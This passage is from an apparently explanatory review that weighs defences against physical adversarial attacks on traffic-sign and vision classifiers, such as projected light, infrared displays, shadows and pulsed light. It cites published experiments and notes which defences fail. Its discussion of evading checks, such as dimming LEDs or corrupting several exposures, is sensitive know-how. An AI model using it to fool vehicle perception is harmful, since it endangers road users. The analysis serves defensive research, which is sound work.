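For some pictures, the defender can prove in advance that no permitted patch will change the output. The proof requires the classifier to label the clean picture correctly with each mask applied alone and with each pair applied together, which in this example means 36 masks and 630 pairs.

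Suppose an attacker then adds a patch. One of the masks, $m^*$, hides it completely, so the picture under $m^*$ is the same as the clean picture under that mask and gets the correct label. If all the first-round labels agree, they must be correct. If they disagree, the program rejects any wrong label it tests in the second round, because adding $m^*$ hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the program accepts it because the picture under $m^*$ keeps that label whatever second mask is added. If the correct label is in the majority, the program returns it after rejecting the minority labels.

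Certified robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which a defence is proven to give the right label under any permitted attack. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) explains that this is a lower bound on accuracy under such attacks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser achieves 83.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet without an attack and 62.1 per cent certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. For about a fifth of the pictures, the defence gives the right label without an attack but can't guarantee it under one. PatchCleanser also needs at least 36 predictions per picture in this example, which could be a heavy load for a car's computer.

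### Why light over the whole object escapes the guarantee

The proof works only if a single mask hides every pixel that the attacker changed. Larger patches therefore need larger masks, as noted in *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to classifiers that give several labels at once. With the same number of masks, a patch half as wide as the picture needs masks that each cover a third of the picture. Two of these masks can hide nearly two thirds of it, so few pictures would keep the correct label under every pair.

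If a projector lights a whole sign and the classifier receives a tight crop of it, the attacker has changed almost every pixel. Any mask that hides the pattern also hides the sign, so the defender can't use masking to prove that the classifier is robust to the attack.

Even a small light may escape the guarantee, because the proof requires the pixels outside the patch to stay exactly as they were. The smallest rotating infrared display was only 10 centimetres wide, but its glare can spread beyond the blades. A bright display also makes the camera reduce its exposure, which is why Kühr and colleagues observed different brightness in pictures of their differently sized displays. Even a small change in exposure is enough to invalidate the proof.

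Some invasive attacks also fall outside the guarantee, which depends on the size and shape of the change and not on whether the attacker touched the object. Eykholt and colleagues' poster covered the whole stop sign, and their stickers covered several separate areas.

### Projected light against a patch detector

SentiNet also relies on the pattern being compact, but it only detects attacks and doesn't recover the correct label. It finds the region of the picture that most influenced the classifier and pastes that region onto other pictures. If this changes their labels, the region is probably an adversarial patch.

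Lovisotto and colleagues tested SentiNet on stop signs lit by their projector attack, SLAP. Across two sign classifiers and five light levels, SLAP escaped detection in 93 to 100 per cent of frames. They had not designed the patterns to evade SentiNet. They attribute the result to the large area that the projected light affects, which made the frames hard for the detector to distinguish from ordinary ones.

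The SLAP experiment is good evidence that SentiNet is a poor defence against projectors, but the percentages are less informative than they seem. At 600 lux, SLAP hid the sign from the German classifier in only 12.8 per cent of video frames, yet 95 per cent of the frames tested counted as escapes from SentiNet, probably including many with no successful attack to detect. Lovisotto and colleagues didn't report results for stickers in the same setup, so the experiment doesn't measure how much better SentiNet does against an invasive attack.

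Face-recognition systems have detectors for printed photographs, masks and other objects that people hold up to a camera. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), Nguyen and colleagues suspected that these detectors would be inadequate against changing light, but left the test for later work.

### Random resizing and adversarial training

Lovisotto and colleagues tested two other defences on the same sign classifiers. One randomly changes the size and position of the picture before classification, to try to disrupt attack patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. The other, adversarial training, teaches the classifier to label altered pictures correctly. The table shows the share of frames in which the classifier failed to recognise the stop sign under attack.

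| Light (lux) | German: no defence | German: resizing | German: training | American: no defence | American: resizing | American: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 99.96% | 99.55% | 20.23% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| 180 | 90.53% | 90.02% | 23.57% | 99.95% | 99.90% | 0.88% |
| 300 | 56.51% | 86.78% | 48.18% | 99.81% | 99.98% | 0.00% |
| 440 | 56.34% | 82.96% | 40.24% | 98.44% | 99.95% | 0.59% |
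| 600 | 12.79% | 51.37% | 10.91% | 69.05% | 95.71% | 0.04% |

Random resizing didn't help in dim light, and in brighter light the classifiers missed the sign much more often with the defence than without it. SLAP's optimisation already averages over many sizes and positions, so the attack was in effect adapted to this defence in advance. Sticker attacks typically use the same averaging, so random resizing would probably do little against them either. Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the extra errors to the classifiers' training, which hadn't included enough variation for them to cope with resized pictures.

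For adversarial training, they altered each training picture $x$ with the fast gradient sign method, a standard digital attack, and minimised

$$J\big(f(x),y\big)+0.2\,J\big(f(x'),y\big),\qquad x'=x+0.2\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x J(f(x),y)\big)$$

$J$ is the classifier's error on the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase that error, and the sign function moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases it. The classifier learns from both the original picture and a copy with this fine noise added.

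The defence reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, from 98.47 to 98.08 per cent for the German classifier and from 95.9 to 95.55 per cent for the American one. It made the American classifier almost immune, but the German one still missed the sign in nearly half the frames at 300 lux.

However, Lovisotto and colleagues computed the patterns for the original classifiers and showed the same videos to the retrained ones, a setup they describe as an adaptive defender without an adaptive adversary. An attacker with white-box access could compute new patterns for the retrained classifier, and these might work much better.

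The experiment also can't separate the effect of the noise from that of retraining. Patterns designed for one network often fail on another, so some of the improvement may have come from replacing the classifier. The researchers trained ordinary versions of the new classifiers to compare accuracy, but they give no separate attack success rates for them.

### Light shapes absent from training

The training pictures contained digital noise but no projected light, so in this limited sense the protection carried over to a kind of attack absent from training. Retraining also made patterns designed for other networks less effective. At 120 lux, the pattern for the German classifier had fooled the original American one in 51.4 per cent of frames, but it never fooled the retrained American one. In tests at three light levels, the only pattern that still worked on a retrained classifier was the one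 designed for the original German classifier, and it worked only on the retrained German one.

Lovisotto and colleagues didn't include shadows or laser beams, and there is reason to doubt that the protection extends to them. The training noise brightens some pixels and darkens their neighbours, whereas a shadow darkens a whole area and a laser beam adds a bright coloured stripe. A classifier that has learned to ignore fine noise may therefore still react to a triangular shadow across a sign.

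A classifier trained only on the attacker's current shape could still be fooled by others. Zhong and colleagues found that nine-sided shadows fooled classifiers more often than triangles, so a defender who trained only on triangles would need to test other shapes too. The defender would also have to repeat the attacker's search on the retrained classifier, because shadows and beams have few enough settings that an attacker can easily search again.

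### Filtering or recognising infrared light

An infrared filter removes the attacker's light before it reaches the sensor. Kühr and colleagues photographed their rotating infrared display with the same type of sensor, with and without a filter. Both classifiers mislabelled every unfiltered picture. They labelled all the filtered pictures correctly, with an average confidence of about 93 per cent. Repeating the test with a different light shape gave the same result.

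This is the clearest result for any camera defence here, and it doesn't depend on which classifier the car uses. Kühr and colleagues expect the defence to work against other infrared attacks too. But they didn't measure how much a filter would reduce accuracy on ordinary night scenes. Fitting filters to cars already on the road may also be impractical.

Sources disagree about how many cars already have an infrared filter on their cameras. Zimmer and colleagues report that carmakers often leave the filter out, while Khan and colleagues write that automotive cameras have filters blocking light above roughly 700 nanometres. Khan and colleagues add that an attacker could use a much stronger laser to get some infrared light through. If a filter let through 1 per cent of the light, the attacker would need 100 times the power for the same effect. It would be simpler to switch to visible light, which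 these filters are designed to let through. Kühr and colleagues built a visible version of their display but didn't test it against their defences.

They also proposed a software check for cameras without a filter. Infrared light appears magenta on their sensor, so very high red and blue readings are more common than very high green ones around a bright infrared source. The program finds areas where all three colours are close to their maximum, then counts the very high readings of each colour in the surrounding pixels. It raises an alarm if the red and blue counts are both higher than the green count.

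Kühr and colleagues ran the check on more than 180,000 pictures from their experiments. Its detection rate for attacked frames ranged from 55 per cent, for a 20-centimetre display on a speed-limit sign, to 99 per cent, for a stop sign at night. They note that detection was worse for smaller displays, but size doesn't fully explain the results. The check detected the 15-centimetre display in 98 per cent of frames and did better on the 10-centimetre display than on the 20-centimetre one.

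The check raised only two false alarms on about 27,000 pictures that showed no attack. At 30 frames a second, that is 15 minutes of video, so the same rate in a car would mean eight false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row could reduce this. However, the pictures came from the researchers' own test scenes, and the tail lights, coloured signs and low sun on ordinary roads might confuse the check more often.

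The check also needs adjusting for each sensor's colour response. An attacker who knew about the check might dim the LEDs until no area reached maximum brightness. Kühr and colleagues didn't test whether a dimmer display would still fool the classifier.

### Changing or checking the exposures

Pulsed light disrupts cameras that merge several exposures by making the exposures disagree. Domeke and colleagues, who developed the FLASH attack, proposed removing the suspicious exposure before the camera merges them:

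1. The program measures the brightness of the short, medium and long exposures.
2. It compares each measurement with a clean or recent reference.
3. If one exposure differs by too much, the program excludes it or gives it almost no weight.
4. It builds the picture from the remaining exposures.

They tested this in their own image-processing program, using simulated night scenes, because commercial cameras don't give access to the separate exposures. They corrupted the long exposure in 756 cases. The program identified it every time and never rejected a clean exposure. The median error in the picture's brightness fell from 60.46 to 12.60 per cent.

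The perfect detection rate reflects a narrow test. Domeke and colleagues corrupted only the long exposure each time, and the program could reject only one exposure. An attacker might corrupt two exposures, or increase the light gradually so that the recent reference became corrupted too. Ordinary events such as passing headlights could also make the exposures inconsistent, and rejecting one would then discard useful detail. The prototype added about 109 milliseconds to each picture, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second, although the researchers hadn't optimised it for speed.

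The test measured brightness, not the classifier's labels, so it doesn't show how many classification errors the defence would prevent. The defence also doesn't protect against stickers, which look consistent across exposures.

Sensors that capture bright and dark detail at the same moment would remove the timing gap that FLASH exploits. Domeke and colleagues don't expect the attack to work on these sensors, but they didn't test any.

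They also suggest randomly shifting the timing of each exposure or frame so that regular pulses don't keep producing the same effect. This would require access to the camera's software and could disrupt systems that expect frames at fixed intervals. The proposal is untested. Shifting only the start of each frame would probably do little against the coloured LED stripes of Sayles and colleagues, who designed their patterns to work with random starting rows. Varying the exposure time or the delay between rows might disrupt those stripes more, because both determine how the light signal appears in the picture.

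### Lighting the scene

Gnanasambandam and colleagues suggest two ways to protect an object from projected patterns. The defender could light it so brightly that its important features nearly reach the camera's maximum brightness, or shine a constant pattern of their own onto it. They tested neither, but their optical model shows why strong light might help.

In the earlier example of grey fabric in a dim room, the projector could produce any reading from 0.20 to 0.80. If the defender's lamp alone raises the reading to 0.90 and the camera keeps its exposure fixed, the projector can only produce readings from 0.90 to 1. If the camera instead reduces its exposure, it also records less of the projector's light.

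The lamp may also harm ordinary recognition. If the white letters and red background of a stop sign both approach the camera's maximum brightness, the camera can't distinguish them, so the defender would have to brighten the sign without losing that contrast. An attacker could account for a constant pattern by taking the calibration photographs with the pattern already in place and including it in the model as ambient light.

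Extra light could also fill in a shadow. Domeke and colleagues suggest that cameras with their own spotlight or infrared lamp could use it to weaken pulsed-light attacks. They didn't test this defence, but they found that even weak ambient light removed most of FLASH's effect on the iPhone, which gives the idea some indirect support.

Added lighting does not protect against stickers, because they reflect the light along with the rest of the sign, and it might make them more visible to a camera at night. Lighting is most practical at a checkout or an entrance, where the defender controls the room. On a road, someone would have to install and power a lamp at each protected sign.

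### Comparing frames and consulting a map

A car can compare its readings over several frames and ignore labels that appear only briefly. This works only against intermittent errors, so it would not have stopped Zhong and colleagues' shadow in sunlight, which produced a steady wrong label. Looking for sudden changes is also unreliable, as Köhler and colleagues' monitor missed most of the frames with laser stripes. Spatial memorization, in which a car keeps a recognised sign in memory, makes real signs harder to hide but also makes fake ones persist longer.

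A map of permanent signs could help against both hidden and fake signs, whether the attacker uses a sticker or light, by alerting the car to a missing stop sign or an unexpected speed limit. But roadworks and recent changes also produce signs that aren't on the map. The car would need a rule for when the camera should override the map, because it would miss genuine temporary signs if the map always took priority and lose the map's protection if the camera always did.

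### Whether other sensors are enough

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with radar and lidar. In one common method, late fusion, each sensor's software finds objects separately. A program then projects the lidar's box for an object into the camera image and treats the lidar and camera detections as the same object if their boxes overlap enough.

Checking camera detections against lidar can help when an attack hides a pedestrian from the camera, because the lidar still measures a solid object. It is much less useful for road signs. If a sticker or projector makes the camera system classify a stop sign as "speed limit 50", the lidar still detects a flat board in the same place, so the boxes match and the wrong label passes the check. Domeke and colleagues similarly note that radar and lidar may not be able to recover the meaning of lane markings and traffic lights. They add that a system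 may keep relying on a corrupted camera as long as it sends valid pictures.

Extra sensors should be more effective against a flat projected figure, but only if the car gives their readings priority over the camera's. The Tesla that Nassi and colleagues tested apparently did not do this.

Khan and colleagues' review gives little reason to assume that combining sensors is a sufficient defence. They found that 16 of the 48 studies they examined proposed it, often without evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Only seven studies attacked systems that combine sensors. In three of these, the attackers manipulated just one sensor, so a second sensor doesn't automatically correct for the first. Another team used physical objects to disrupt the camera, lidar and radar together.

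Khan and colleagues designed their simulated infrared and lidar attack to defeat sensor fusion. To simulate the infrared light, they pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a camera image, then added matching points to the lidar data. The detector detected the fake pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene.

This attacker adapted to the defence by making both sensors agree, but the experiment is weak evidence about fusion. The paper calls the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but its background section lists PointPillars among methods that process only lidar data. If the detector ignored the camera, the false lidar points alone would explain the result. The experiment also used an ordinary picture of a pedestrian and lidar points that matched real pedestrians, and did not model how sunlight, distance or an infrared filter would weaken the signals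 in a real attack.
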